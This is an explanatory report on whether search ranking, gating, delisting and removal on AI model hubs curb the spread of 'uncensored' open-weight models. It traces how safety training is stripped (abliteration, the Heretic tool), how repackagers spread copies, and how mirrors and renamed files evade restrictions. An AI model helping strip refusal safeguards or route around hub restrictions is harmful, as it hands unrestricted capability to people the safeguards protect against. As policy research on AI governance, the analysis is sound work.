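# Search ranking, delisting and access gates on AI model hubs: do they reduce the spread of dangerous models?

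## What can a model hub do to make a model harder to find or download?

An AI model consists mainly of weights, the numbers (often billions) that are set during training and determine how the model responds. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, and anyone can then download such an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and alter it. People commonly remove the effects of the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Thousands of these "uncensored" models are available for download.

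A model hub is a website where people upload AI models and others can search for and download them. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, treat uploading by third parties as the key feature of these sites, one they share with video platforms and forums. But they stress that a model is a tool as well as content, because whoever downloads it can keep using it to produce text or images. If a hub's operators object to a model, they can make it harder to find, harder to download, or both. The effect depends on how many of the people who wanted the model give up and how many get it elsewhere.

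The largest hub is Hugging Face. It has been the main global platform for open-weight models since 2019, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, an analysis of 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Gorwa and Veale counted over 300,000 model repositories (folders that each hold one model's files and description) there in August 2023. In June 2026 Hugging Face listed 2,977,069 models, roughly ten times as many. Civitai specialises in image-generation models and shows sample pictures next to each one. Ollama, a program for running language models on a personal computer, has its own online library. ModelScope, from the Chinese company Alibaba, offers much the same services as Hugging Face.

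The owner of a model hub decides which models are easy to find there, and Hugging Face may soon have a new owner. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. Nvidia said the site had more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. It promised to keep the site open to models "from every model builder" but made no commitment about how it would rank them. As of October 28 the purchase had not closed, and Nvidia expected it to close in the first half of 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department was examining, on competition grounds, whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI".

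### How people reach a model

Many visitors start with search, where a model's visibility depends partly on what its uploader wrote. Each model has a descriptive page, the model card, and the uploader can put structured labels at the top. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, these labels support discovery and let users filter the list of models. The filters cover the task, the model's size and the programs that can run it, such as Ollama and LM Studio.

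Other visitors browse the Models page, which sorts by "Trending". Hugging Face does not seem to publish the formula. When a user asked about it in the forum thread *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?*, another user replied with a guess that the criteria were not public. Small design choices on this page can matter as much as a decision about any single model. In May 2026 Hugging Face (2026) added a "Base only" switch that hides every model derived from another one, without anyone having to judge whether a model is dangerous. Uncensored models are by definition altered versions of other models, so a visitor who uses the switch should see hardly any of them, provided that the uploaders labelled them correctly.

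People can reach a model without searching or browsing the hub if they have a direct link, which can come from a chat group, a video description or a list on another website. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found such models on the site using a spreadsheet that two researchers had supplied.

The last route is a command in a program. A developer types the model's identifier (the uploader's name followed by the model's name), and the software downloads the files without anyone opening a web page. In the setup Hugging Face describes for Dell customers, the program downloads the weights each time it starts. It needs only the identifier and, if the model has an access gate, a token that proves the user has permission.

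### Four measures, from mild to severe

| Measure | What the hub does | Routes affected |
|---|---|---|
| Downranking | Shows the model lower or less often in search results, trending lists and recommendations | Search and browsing, in part |
| Gating | Requires a login, accepted terms or approval before download | All |
| Delisting | Hides the model from search and lists but keeps its files at the same address | Search and browsing, completely |
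| Removal | Stops serving the files | All |

This order is only rough, because a gate that approves everyone automatically is a smaller obstacle than delisting, while a gate where the uploader vets each applicant can keep out nearly everyone. Gorwa and Veale place such measures on a scale from "soft" (reduced visibility) to "hard" (removal). They found that hubs generally prefer not to remove a model that has any plausible good use.

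Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* (2023) lists four measures its staff consider when the community flags a model as high risk: reducing its visibility in the trending tab and in feeds, asking the uploader to turn on gating, asking the uploader to make the model private, and disabling access. Two of the four are requests to the uploader, who may have published the model so that everyone could have it. Making a model private goes further than delisting it, because the public can no longer download the files even with the link.

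Hugging Face's later content policy, dated April 10, 2025, keeps a similar range of actions. They include asking the user for changes, "unranking" the content, adding a warning label, removing or disabling access, and closing the account, according to *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The unranking clause was still in the version captured in August 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* (2026). The quoted list does not define unranking, which could mean moving content lower in the hub's listings or removing it from them altogether. Gorwa and Veale could not tell how much Hugging Face relied on reducing visibility because there were no public records of it.

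In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from an extremist message board, to Hugging Face, which had no content policy that covered it. Three days later the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but was willing to leave the model online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the page's interactive demo and one-click deployment. Those steps would have deterred casual visitors but left the files available to anyone able to run them. Staff eventually blocked access completely.

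Access gates vary in strictness. On Hugging Face the uploader sets the gate, and models have none by default. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the default gate approves users automatically as soon as they share their contact details. The uploader can instead choose manual approval and accept or reject each person. Uploaders can withdraw access later in either mode, but this only stops future downloads. Gorwa and Veale doubted that automatic approval prevents much abuse, since hubs did not verify the contact details, and suggested that one could see it as "friction theatre". An automatic gate may still put off people who have only a passing interest or do not want their name on a list.

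The "Not For All Audiences" label adds a message to a model's page but, unlike a gate, requires no login or approval. Visitors see a pop-up, click "View Content" and continue as normal. Users can turn the pop-up off permanently in their settings. ConductAtlas' *Not-For-All-Audiences Content Tagging*, which takes its wording from Hugging Face's guidelines, also describes a message that users can click through. Anyone can propose the tag for someone else's model, as Hugging Face staff member no-mad did in *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*. A person who downloads the model with a command should never see the message, since it appears on the web page.

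### Why downloads are not users

The download count is the obvious measure of how well any of these restrictions work. On Hugging Face, it records requests to a server, which correspond only loosely to the number of people downloading a model.

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts one download for each request to certain "query files" in a repository. The query file is often config.json, a short settings file. The count includes both GET requests, which fetch a file, and HEAD requests, which retrieve only details such as its size. A program that checks for updates every time it starts can therefore raise the count without downloading any weights. Many of the compressed copies that people re-upload to run on ordinary computers use a format called GGUF. Hugging Face counts every GGUF file, so a user who downloads a whole repository of them is counted several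 times, though it notes that most people download only one file.

Hugging Face counts repeat downloads of a model in full. Its figures are "not deduplicated by user", according to *Publisher Analytics*, so a server that reloads a model every night adds about thirty downloads a month. For datasets, the company counts all the files that one internet address fetches within five minutes as a single download, according to *Datasets Download Stats*. Gorwa and Veale found the resulting mismatch in 2023, when the most popular repositories each reported 40 to 60 million downloads in a month but an outside estimate put visits to the entire site at about 18 million.

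The count can also be too low. In the forum thread *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, an uploader complained that downloads by direct link and through Hugging Face's own Python library did not register. Staff pointed to the rules on query files. The all-time total can also fall. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a user who took daily snapshots reported that the all-time counters of three popular models fell by 3.6 to 10.4 percent over five days in June 2026. One of them, Qwen3.5-4B, lost 1.7 million downloads. Hugging Face staff called it a known issue. If the site had downranked one of those models that week, an observer could easily have mistaken the drop for an effect of the downranking.

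Publishers on Hugging Face's Enterprise Plus plan can buy logs that separate users by a scrambled identifier, but only for their own models. Outside researchers have only the public download totals. They can use these to compare a model's downloads before and after a restriction, ideally alongside similar models that the hub left alone. Automated traffic will blur the comparison, though. A script that requests a model by name is unaffected by the model's search rank, so if scripts account for most downloads, the total will barely change after downranking, even if no human visitor finds the page anymore.

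### A yardstick

A simple formula makes the measures comparable with one another, and with restrictions on other kinds of platform:

R = p × e × (1 − d)

R is the net reduction in downloads, p is the share of downloads that come through the restricted route, and e is the share of those that the restriction blocks. Displacement, d, is the share of deterred users who get the same item or an equivalent elsewhere.

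Suppose a model gets 1,000 downloads a month, half of them through search (p = 0.5). The hub pushes the model far down the search results, and 80 percent of the people who would have found it that way no longer do (e = 0.8). This blocks 400 downloads. A quarter of those people get the model some other way (d = 0.25), which restores 100 downloads. The net loss is 300 downloads, or 30 percent. These values are illustrative, and realistic ones are hard to find.

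Full removal closes every route on the hub, so p and e both equal 1 and the reduction depends only on displacement (R = 1 − d). If 70 percent of users find a mirror (a copy of the same files kept on another account, site or network), the reduction is 30 percent, the same as for downranking in the example. With gating, p is also 1, but e is the share of people who turn back at the gate or whom the uploader rejects. With delisting, e is close to 1, but p limits the effect. If only a fifth of downloads come through search and lists, hiding the model can cut the total by at most a fifth.

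Displacement can also happen within the same hub. If a hub demotes one uncensored model and leaves twenty similar ones in place, the next model moves up in the search results and most searchers will take it instead. Displacement for the demoted model is then close to 1, however well the demotion worked. Restricting the whole group at once lowers displacement, but requires the hub to make many more decisions.

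The value of p also depends a great deal on whether one counts downloads or people. Suppose that 100 people find a model through search and download it once each, while ten servers fetch it by command 100 times each. Search then accounts for 9 percent of downloads (100 of 1,100) but 91 percent of downloaders (100 of 110). Some of the servers' owners probably also found the model through search, but the log would record all their later downloads under the command. The number of people is usually the better measure of a dangerous model's spread, but outsiders cannot get it.

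The formula doesn't account for restrictions that raise demand, because R can't fall below zero when d is between 0 and 1. News of a coming removal can prompt people to rush to download a model. Gorwa and Veale quote a Civitai user who reacted to tighter rules in 2023 by spending an hour downloading every celebrity model on a list of favourites. Measuring the drop in downloads after the rules took effect would not have counted those copies.

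## How do models with their safeguards removed spread?

An uncensored model usually goes through several people before it reaches a user. Someone removes the safeguards from a model that a company has published, and someone else compresses the result so that it runs on an ordinary computer. A registry such as Ollama's may then list it, and programmers build it into applications. Some of these stages involve thousands of people and others only a handful, so the effect of a restriction depends on which stage it targets.

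### The route of one model

In March 2024 the French company Mistral AI released version 0.2 of a language model with about 7 billion weights. The developer Eric Hartford trained it further to make Dolphin 2.8, which Ollama lists as uncensored. An account named QuantFactory uploaded a repackaged copy of Dolphin to Hugging Face. Repackaging mostly means quantization, or storing each weight with fewer bits. Seven billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each but about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, small enough to fit in an ordinary laptop's memory.

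Ollama added Dolphin 2.8 to its library under the name dolphin-mistral. The listing is dated March 31, 2024, so less than a month after Mistral's release, anyone could install the uncensored version with one command. Ollama shows 1.3 million downloads (it calls them "pulls") for dolphin-mistral.

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found a repackaged copy of Dolphin 2.8 in Muah.AI, a paid erotic role-play service. The service offered it as an option named "LLMv1 (NSFW)", which the researchers identified by reading users' discussions on its Discord server. Muah.AI had more than 14,000 active users. A service like this needs to download a model only once, so a single download on the hub can represent thousands of users.

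### Many producers, few repackagers

The most detailed survey of this supply chain is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which the AI security company published in September. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had uploaded. This gave them 17,727 candidate repositories. They had GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, sort the candidates by reading each one's details:

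| Category | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Repackaged copies | 8,164 |
| Merges (blends of several models) | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safeguards | 178 |
| False positives | 5,367 |

The repositories date from January 2024 to early March 2026. There are on average 2.4 repackaged copies for every original. Other people made about 1,800 copies of the 192 originals from one account, huihui-ai, or more than nine per original. The average for all other originals is just under two.

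The people who alter models and the people who repackage them are mostly different. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that had produced an original uncensored model and at least 1,011 that had repackaged one. Only 24 percent of the producers also repackaged models, and 61 percent had published just one uncensored model. Producers worked from whichever open-weight models were popular. Versions of Chinese models rose from 1 percent of new uploads in early 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025, mainly because of Alibaba's Qwen family. They have stayed near half since then. If one company stopped publishing weights, producers could still use many models from other companies.

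Repackaging is far more concentrated. Three accounts made 52 percent of all the copies: mradermacher (2,905), Triangle104 (936) and RichardErkhov (364). They may not all be independent, since RichardErkhov's owner claims to belong to "Team mradermacher". Together, mradermacher and RichardErkhov made 40 percent of the copies. The mradermacher team has automated much of its work and takes requests from the public, so anyone can ask for a compressed version of a new uncensored model. Its request page has about 3,000 discussions.

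### Output after automated tools appeared

Removing a model's safeguards required some knowledge of its internal workings until November 2025, when people began using Heretic, a free program that automates the job. According to 10a Labs, producers published about 89 original models with safeguards removed a month over the previous 22 months, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. It also reports that the number of accounts that had ever produced one rose from roughly 640 to 1,055 in those four and a half months.

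Heretic probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54 percent of new originals in early 2026, and the other 46 percent would come to about 155 a month, still well above the old rate. Some of those may be Heretic models whose makers didn't mention the tool, since 21 percent of all originals carried no information about how they were made. Whatever the cause, a hub that wanted to review every new original would have had almost four times as many to check.

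Simpler counts also show fast growth. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models (a common label for models altered to stop them refusing requests), up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) put the number tagged abliterated, uncensored or heretic at more than 6,500 in July. It also names altered versions of recent models, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1, so the supply is not limited to old and weak models.

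The tag counts are much lower than the 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs had found by March. Different definitions explain part of the gap, but the gap still suggests that a hub acting only on these three tags would miss many uncensored models. Uploaders could also stop using the tags.

### Why the counts differ

Two earlier studies reached different totals. Lin and colleagues started with 17,104 text models, most of them found by searching Hugging Face for terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW". They then linked each model to the models and datasets it came from and trained a classifier on those links. The classifier could flag a model trained on a known toxic dataset, for instance, even if the model's description did not mention safeguards. It identified 11,598 uncensored models as of July 1, 2025.

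Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, identified models only by keywords in their names, tags and descriptions. Removing image generators and other unrelated types left 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts as of September 9, 2025. One keyword was "roleplay", so the total may include ordinary models for chatting with fictional characters.

| Study | What it counts | Total | Share that are repackaged copies |
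|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Repositories that GPT-5 linked to the removal of safeguards | 12,360 | 66% |
| Lin and colleagues | Text models that a classifier judged to lack safeguards | 11,598 | 75% |
| Sokhansanj | Text models that matched a keyword | 8,608 | At least 54% |

10a Labs' figure of 3,471 is much smaller than the other two studies' totals because it counts only originals. With copies included, the three totals are similar. 10a Labs also left out everything published before 2024, whereas Lin and colleagues started in March 2022 and stopped before Heretic existed.

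Estimates of how often people download "uncensored models" depend heavily on whether they count a few borderline cases. The definition has a smaller effect on the number of models. Lin and colleagues included models that never had safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Mistral released without any and which had almost 20 million downloads. The repositories in Sokhansanj's dataset had 43.1 million downloads in total, and adding this one model would have raised that figure by nearly half. The ten most downloaded models on Lin and colleagues' list account for about 47 percent of its downloads, and several of them are general-purpose releases by their original developers.

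The studies agree more closely on the ratio of copies to originals. Lin and colleagues' data contain 2.9 compressed models for every model of another kind, not far from 10a Labs' 2.4 per original. The two teams identified the models by different methods, so the ratio is unlikely to be an artifact of one method.

None of the totals is precise. 10a Labs did not check GPT-5's sorting against human judgment, so the number of models it miscategorized is unknown. Lin and colleagues tested a sample of 84 models they had classed as uncensored and confirmed that all 84 were. But all three studies found candidates largely through keyword searches, so they could have missed models with innocuous names and blank descriptions.

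They also searched only one hub for models. Lin and colleagues looked up their 11,598 models on five smaller hubs and found 3,826 of them, or 33 percent, under the same uploader and model name. Most were on OpenCSG and ModelScope. The search would have missed renamed copies, so the true overlap is probably higher.

### Ease of installation and the growth of applications

A large supply of models does not mean that many people use them. To study use, 10a Labs searched GitHub, the main website where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that include, recommend or default to an uncensored model. Developers created about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, months before Heretic increased the supply of models, so the extra supply cannot have started the faster growth.

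10a Labs attributes the growth to easier installation, and to Ollama in particular. Ollama appears in the introductory documentation of 43 percent of the applications, while 14 percent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. The Dolphin family, which is available in Ollama's library, powers 499 applications (30 percent). Models from huihui-ai power only 109, even though they led to the most copies of any producer's models, according to 10a Labs. This suggests that the number of copies on Hugging Face does not determine how many applications use a producer's models.

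The comparison between Dolphin and huihui-ai is suggestive, but Dolphin had other advantages. It is older and better known, and it appears in many tutorials and lists that programmers copy from. AI coding assistants could also explain the timing, since they improved quickly during 2025 and made applications of every kind easier to write. A stronger test would compare the growth in uncensored applications with the growth in applications that use ordinary models through Ollama. If both grew at the same pace, the cause could be Ollama or coding assistants, but not anything specific to uncensored models.

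The 43 percent figure shows that the Ollama program is popular with programmers, but not how many of them depend on Ollama's library. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the program can run any of the hub's public GGUF files with a single command, without using that library. An application that mentions Ollama may therefore get its model from mradermacher's page on Hugging Face.

Most people who use Ollama do not seem to use it for uncensored models. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year and found 152,137 addresses with an Ollama server open to the public. The ten most common models on these servers were all mainstream releases, such as versions of Llama and Mistral, and none was a Dolphin model. The sample does not represent all Ollama users, because many of the servers ran in commercial data centres and the scan would miss private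 laptops. Still, restricting uncensored models in Ollama's library would probably not affect most of its users.

### Where a restriction would have the most effect

Removing originals one at a time looks like the least promising approach. More than a thousand accounts produce them, most have published only one, and existing copies stay online under other people's names. Repackaging, which 10a Labs calls the ecosystem's "narrowest point", involves far fewer accounts for a hub to act against.

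That argument assumes that people use the repackaged copies. In Sokhansanj's study, compressed models made up 47.5 percent of repositories but only 10.1 percent of downloads, which seems to contradict this assumption. Sokhansanj concludes that most users prefer the full-size versions. But the 10.1 percent is hard to reconcile with the study's other download figures. It amounts to a little over 4 million of the 43.1 million downloads, while mradermacher, whose uploads 10a Labs classes as repackaged copies, had 9.2 million alone. The likely cause is that Sokhansanj treated repositories with no stated compression level as uncompressed, and GGUF repositories often hold files at several levels without stating any in their names.

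Evidence from Ollama servers also suggests that people use compressed models. *Silent Brothers*, a scan of 175,108 exposed servers by the security research group SentinelLABS with the search company Censys, found that 4-bit formats made up 72 percent of the compression formats in use and 16-bit formats 19 percent. The scan covered models of all kinds, but people who run uncensored models have the same reasons to save memory.

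Downloads are even more concentrated than copies. The body of Sokhansanj's paper gives the top five accounts 60.6 percent of downloads. The top 20 had 85.8 percent, and mradermacher had 21.5 percent, the largest share the paper reports for any single account. The abstract attributes over 60 percent to the top 5 percent of accounts, but this appears to be a mistake for the top five accounts, because 5 percent of the 1,303 accounts would be 65 accounts, which would have at least 85.8 percent.

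These shares set an upper limit on what a hub could achieve by acting against a few accounts. If Hugging Face had removed all the uncensored models of the top five accounts, it would have blocked 60.6 percent of the downloads in the dataset. If half of the deterred users had then found an equivalent elsewhere (d = 0.5), the net reduction would have been about 30 percent. If 90 percent had done so (d = 0.9), it would have been 6 percent.

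There are good reasons to expect d to be high. In *EvoCache*, Wang and Buyya (2026) examined the 1,000 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, which hold models of all kinds. Of the 100 most popular models, 61 were available from at least two independent publishers. A user who finds one publisher's page gone can often get the same model from another.

The copies are also hard to detect automatically. A hub can block a known file by its fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's exact contents, but changing a single byte changes the fingerprint. Wang and Buyya compared 738 groups of copies in which different publishers had compressed the same model to the same level. In 724 of them (98.1 percent), no two publishers had an identical file, so blocking one publisher's file would not have blocked the others.

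A better way to find copies is to use the labels uploaders add to name the model theirs derives from. Wang and Buyya grouped the repositories this way, and 10a Labs identified the underlying model for all but 6.3 percent of its entries. A hub could therefore restrict an original together with most of its copies. But uploaders fill in these labels voluntarily, and those who expected a restriction would have a reason to leave them blank.

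Even a dominant repackager may be replaceable. Sokhansanj notes that an account called TheBloke once supplied many of the most popular compressed models but later became much less active. By September 2025, mradermacher was hosting more uncensored models than anyone else. Compressing a model takes less skill than altering it, and Lin and colleagues list a service run by Hugging Face among the tools people use for compression. Large repackagers save users time, but without them, users could compress models themselves or wait for someone else to start.

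Restricting whole accounts would also affect many ordinary models. RichardErkhov has published more than 26,000 models, and the 364 uncensored copies that 10a Labs found are about 1.4 percent of them. A hub could avoid this by restricting only the uncensored models on each account, but it would have to identify them.

Ollama's library is another chokepoint, because a few listings there cover the Dolphin family, which 30 percent of the applications rely on. Moving these listings down the library's search results would have little effect on existing applications, which request the model by name. Removing the files would break the applications' installation instructions for new users. Programmers could fix the instructions by pointing Ollama to a copy on Hugging Face, so removal would mainly deter people who did not know how to do this or did not bother. Removal would work better if Hugging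 Face restricted the same models at the same time.

Some users would not notice either measure. Venice.ai, which sells online access to models, commissioned an uncensored model from Dolphin's creator. Repackagers on Hugging Face made 73 copies of it, but Venice's customers use the model on the company's servers without downloading it. Others can use Heretic to make an uncensored model from an ordinary one. Its developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told NPR that he was working to keep the tool available in case platforms such as Hugging Face take down abliterated models.

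## Does a model's position in search results change how often it is downloaded?

Downranking reduces a model's downloads only if people choose models partly by their position in a list. Models near the top do get more downloads, possibly because people see them first and may never reach the rest. But good models may also attract users through their quality, and the hub's formula may then move them up because they are popular. If position matters more than quality, a demoted model should lose many of its users. Otherwise, they will scroll down and find it.

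Download counts alone cannot show whether top-ranked models are downloaded more because of their position or because they are better, since either would produce high counts. To separate the two, researchers need a change in position that is unrelated to quality. If an experimenter shuffles a list at random, good and bad items are equally likely to end up at the top, so any advantage the top items have must come from their position. An accidental change can also work, such as an advertisement that pushes everything below it down one place.

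No study seems to have tested whether a model's position in a hub's search results changes how often it is downloaded. Researchers have run similar experiments with songs, hotels and films. The film experiment is about piracy, so it resembles a hub trying to steer people away from models they want.

### Songs and hotels

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website that offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors, mostly teenagers and young adults. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it and then download it for free. A fifth of them saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers split this larger group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts.

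They ran the experiment twice. The first time, all visitors saw the songs in random order. The second time, visitors who could see the counts got a list with the most downloaded song at the top.

*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalyses the data and reports the inequality between songs as a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs get the same number of downloads and close to 1 if a few songs get nearly all of them. Showing download counts in a randomly ordered list raised the coefficient from 0.25 to 0.35. Showing the counts and sorting the list by popularity raised it from 0.20 to 0.51. The songs were the same throughout, so quality cannot explain the increase. Different songs also became the most popular in different worlds. The best songs (those that visitors chose most often without seeing any counts) rarely did badly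 and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of position. Visitors to the sorted lists saw popularity and position together, as visitors to Hugging Face do. The second run also used a different page layout, and 74 percent of its participants were female, compared with 36 percent in the first.

Sorting changed which songs people downloaded but hardly changed how many. In the second run, visitors who saw sorted lists downloaded an average of 1.4 songs each, and those who saw a random order without download counts downloaded 1.5. A song at the bottom of the list therefore lost its downloads mostly to other songs. This supports the worry that a hub gains little by demoting one uncensored model if users download another instead.

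Total downloads can fall if people like the replacements less. In a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants (*Leading the Herd Astray*), Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity ranking, so the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but people downloaded fewer songs overall.

The hotel study better isolates the effect of position because the travel website Expedia showed some of its users hotels in random order. In *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu (2016) analysed 166,036 searches, about a third of them with random results. Hotels in the top five positions had a click rate 6.2 percentage points higher than hotels in position 21 or below, and hotels in positions 6 to 10 had a click rate 2.7 points higher. These differences are large, since people clicked on the average hotel about 4.4 percent of the times it appeared.

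Once people had clicked on a hotel, they were equally likely to book it wherever it had appeared in the random list. In the music data, Krumme and colleagues likewise found that position influenced which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. If models are similar, downranking mainly affects people who would have noticed a model because it ranked high. Those who still reach its page should be about as likely to download it as before.

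Under Expedia's normal ranking, by contrast, people who clicked on a top hotel were also more likely to book it, because Expedia puts the hotels that suit people best at the top. An analyst with only this data would have mistaken part of the effect of quality for an effect of position. Ursu estimates that moving down one position is equivalent to an average price increase of $2.64, while earlier estimates, made without random rankings, went as high as $35. Anyone who estimates the effect of downranking from a hub's ordinary download counts risks exaggerating it in the same way.

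Ursu also used an accidental change in hotels' positions. Expedia often reserves the fifth position for an advertisement, which moves the hotel that would have been fifth down to sixth. Moving down one place lowered the hotel's click rate by about two percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, and some people may have clicked on the advertisement instead, but the data don't include those clicks.

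Expedia released only searches in which the user clicked on at least one hotel, so the data cannot show how many people gave up when the top results were poor. A hub would want to know how many people looking for uncensored models would give up in that situation.

### Pirated films

Sivan, Smith and Telang (*Do Search Engines Influence Media Piracy?*, 2019) tested whether people would choose a legal copy of a film over a pirated one if the pirated copy was harder to find. They built a search engine that took its results from a major search engine and altered them for some users. Participants picked a film they wanted from a list of 50 and searched for a place to get it. Each participant received a $20 prepaid card and kept whatever they did not spend, so those who pirated the film kept all $20.

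In the strong version of the demotion, the researchers replaced every pirate link on the first page with a legal one and put legal links in the top three places on each of the ten pages. People could still find pirate links lower on the later pages. A second experiment, with college-aged participants, added a mild version that changed only the top three results on the first page. Other participants saw results that promoted pirate links.

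| Search results | Pirated the film: general population | Pirated the film: college-aged |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20% | 38% |
| Mild demotion of pirate links | Not tested | 24% |
| Strong demotion of pirate links | 6% | 8% |
| Strong promotion of pirate links | 43% | 61% |

The strong demotion reduced piracy by 72 percent in the general population and 78 percent in the college-aged group. The mild version reduced it by 36 percent, but with only 42 to 49 people in each group, this result could more easily be due to chance.

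Sivan and colleagues found that participants whose first search terms suggested that they wanted a pirated copy were less likely to pirate the film under the strong demotion. Across the two experiments, 21 of the 25 such people who saw unchanged results pirated it, compared with 6 of the 31 who saw the strong demotion. The groups are small, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Many people had expected ranking to make little difference to determined users, and the paper quotes the technology site ExtremeTech: "if someone wants to pirate something, they're going to pirate it". In the first experiment, people with this intent searched about four times each under the strong demotion, compared with two and a half times under normal conditions, so they looked harder before most of them gave up.

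The experiment measures e × (1 − d) in the formula R = p × e × (1 − d), which is the blocking effect after displacement, because the researchers recorded where each person finally got the film. It does not measure p, the share of people who come through search, because the analysis left out anyone who had not used the search engine, which sets p to 1.

The effect would probably be smaller for uncensored models. A legal copy contains the same film, so switching cost participants only money, but an ordinary model does not replace one that never refuses a request. The researchers had also just given participants some money, though a further experiment that paid people only $1.50 had consistent results, so the gift does not explain the whole effect. Participants had to find one film on one occasion, whereas someone who plans to use a model for months has more reason to keep looking. Over time,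 users could also learn to skip the first page or use another site, which the experiment could not test.

The research centre behind the study receives unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, which has an interest in search engines demoting piracy. The researchers say the association had no oversight or editorial control.

The experiment downranked pirate links and also put legal links in their place. Google announced in October 2014 that it would do both, demoting sites with many valid copyright complaints more aggressively and making legal links more prominent, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Google, Search Ranking, and the Fight Against Piracy*. To get a similar effect, a hub would have to demote uncensored models as a group and show ordinary models to people who search for "uncensored", which is a much bigger intervention than moving a few notorious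 models down the list.

### What download figures from hubs can add

Downloads on Hugging Face are concentrated in very few models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* identifies the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Only 2,875 models ever made the weekly list, about 0.15 percent of the 1.88 million on the site, but they account for 49.6 percent of all downloads. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) attributes the same 49.6 percent to 200 models, which looks like a misreading of the study. About half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads in total.

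This kind of concentration doesn't show how much position matters, because it can have several causes. The music experiment showed that sorted lists can produce it, but some models are also much more useful than others, and some get their downloads from software rather than people. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that vLLM, a program for running models, automatically downloads a small model called OPT-125M as part of its own testing, although few people use that model for anything.

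*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 500 models on Hugging Face that classify the sentiment of a text, for example as positive or negative. Using nearly 80,000 human annotations, it found that more popular models did not necessarily perform better. Users would have had trouble identifying the best models from their descriptions, since about 80 percent lacked detailed information and about 88 percent of model authors overstated how well their models performed.

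This weakens the idea that the best models become the most popular, but it does not show that search position made the popular ones popular. People may prefer a model because it is small, comes from a company they know or appears in a tutorial they followed. Sentiment classifiers also differ from uncensored chat models, whose users can tell within minutes whether a model refuses their requests.

*Learning From the Best* (2026) covers far more models (66,909) and compares popular with unpopular ones on 31 features of their documentation, files and technical design. These features can help predict which models are popular, but the comparison can't show whether they cause popularity or result from it. Good documentation might attract users, or developers might write more of it once their model has users.

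Interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face. If uncensored models follow the same pattern, a hub that takes two months to demote one in search results will be too late to affect most of the people interested in it. The trending list may partly cause the early peak, if the list favours new models, but people would probably be curious about new models even without it.

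### How a fake model reached the top of the trending list

Hugging Face does not publish the formula behind its trending list, but an attack in May 2026 gives some idea of what raises a model's rank. Someone uploaded a malicious copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model under the name Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The page repeated OpenAI's description almost word for word but told users to run a file that, on Windows, installed a program for stealing passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The copy reached first place on the trending list. HiddenLayer, the security company that discovered it, says in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) that its page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes after less than 18 hours. Hugging Face removed the copy after HiddenLayer reported it.

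The like and download counts were almost certainly fake. HiddenLayer examined the accounts behind the 667 likes and found that 657 had names that looked automatically generated: 504 consisted of a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 of an adjective, a noun and four digits. The evidence about the downloads is less direct, because HiddenLayer published no analysis of the download traffic. Still, 244,000 downloads in 18 hours is nearly four per second, a high rate for a copy from an unknown account. Downloads would also be easy to fake, since a script can request a file repeatedly.

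The attackers probably faked the activity and so pushed the copy up the list. The case therefore does not show that 244,000 people downloaded malware, or that first place on the list brought the downloads, and the number of real users reached is unknown. It does suggest that recent likes, downloads or both count towards the ranking, though not how much each counts, and that the attackers expected a high position to bring them victims.

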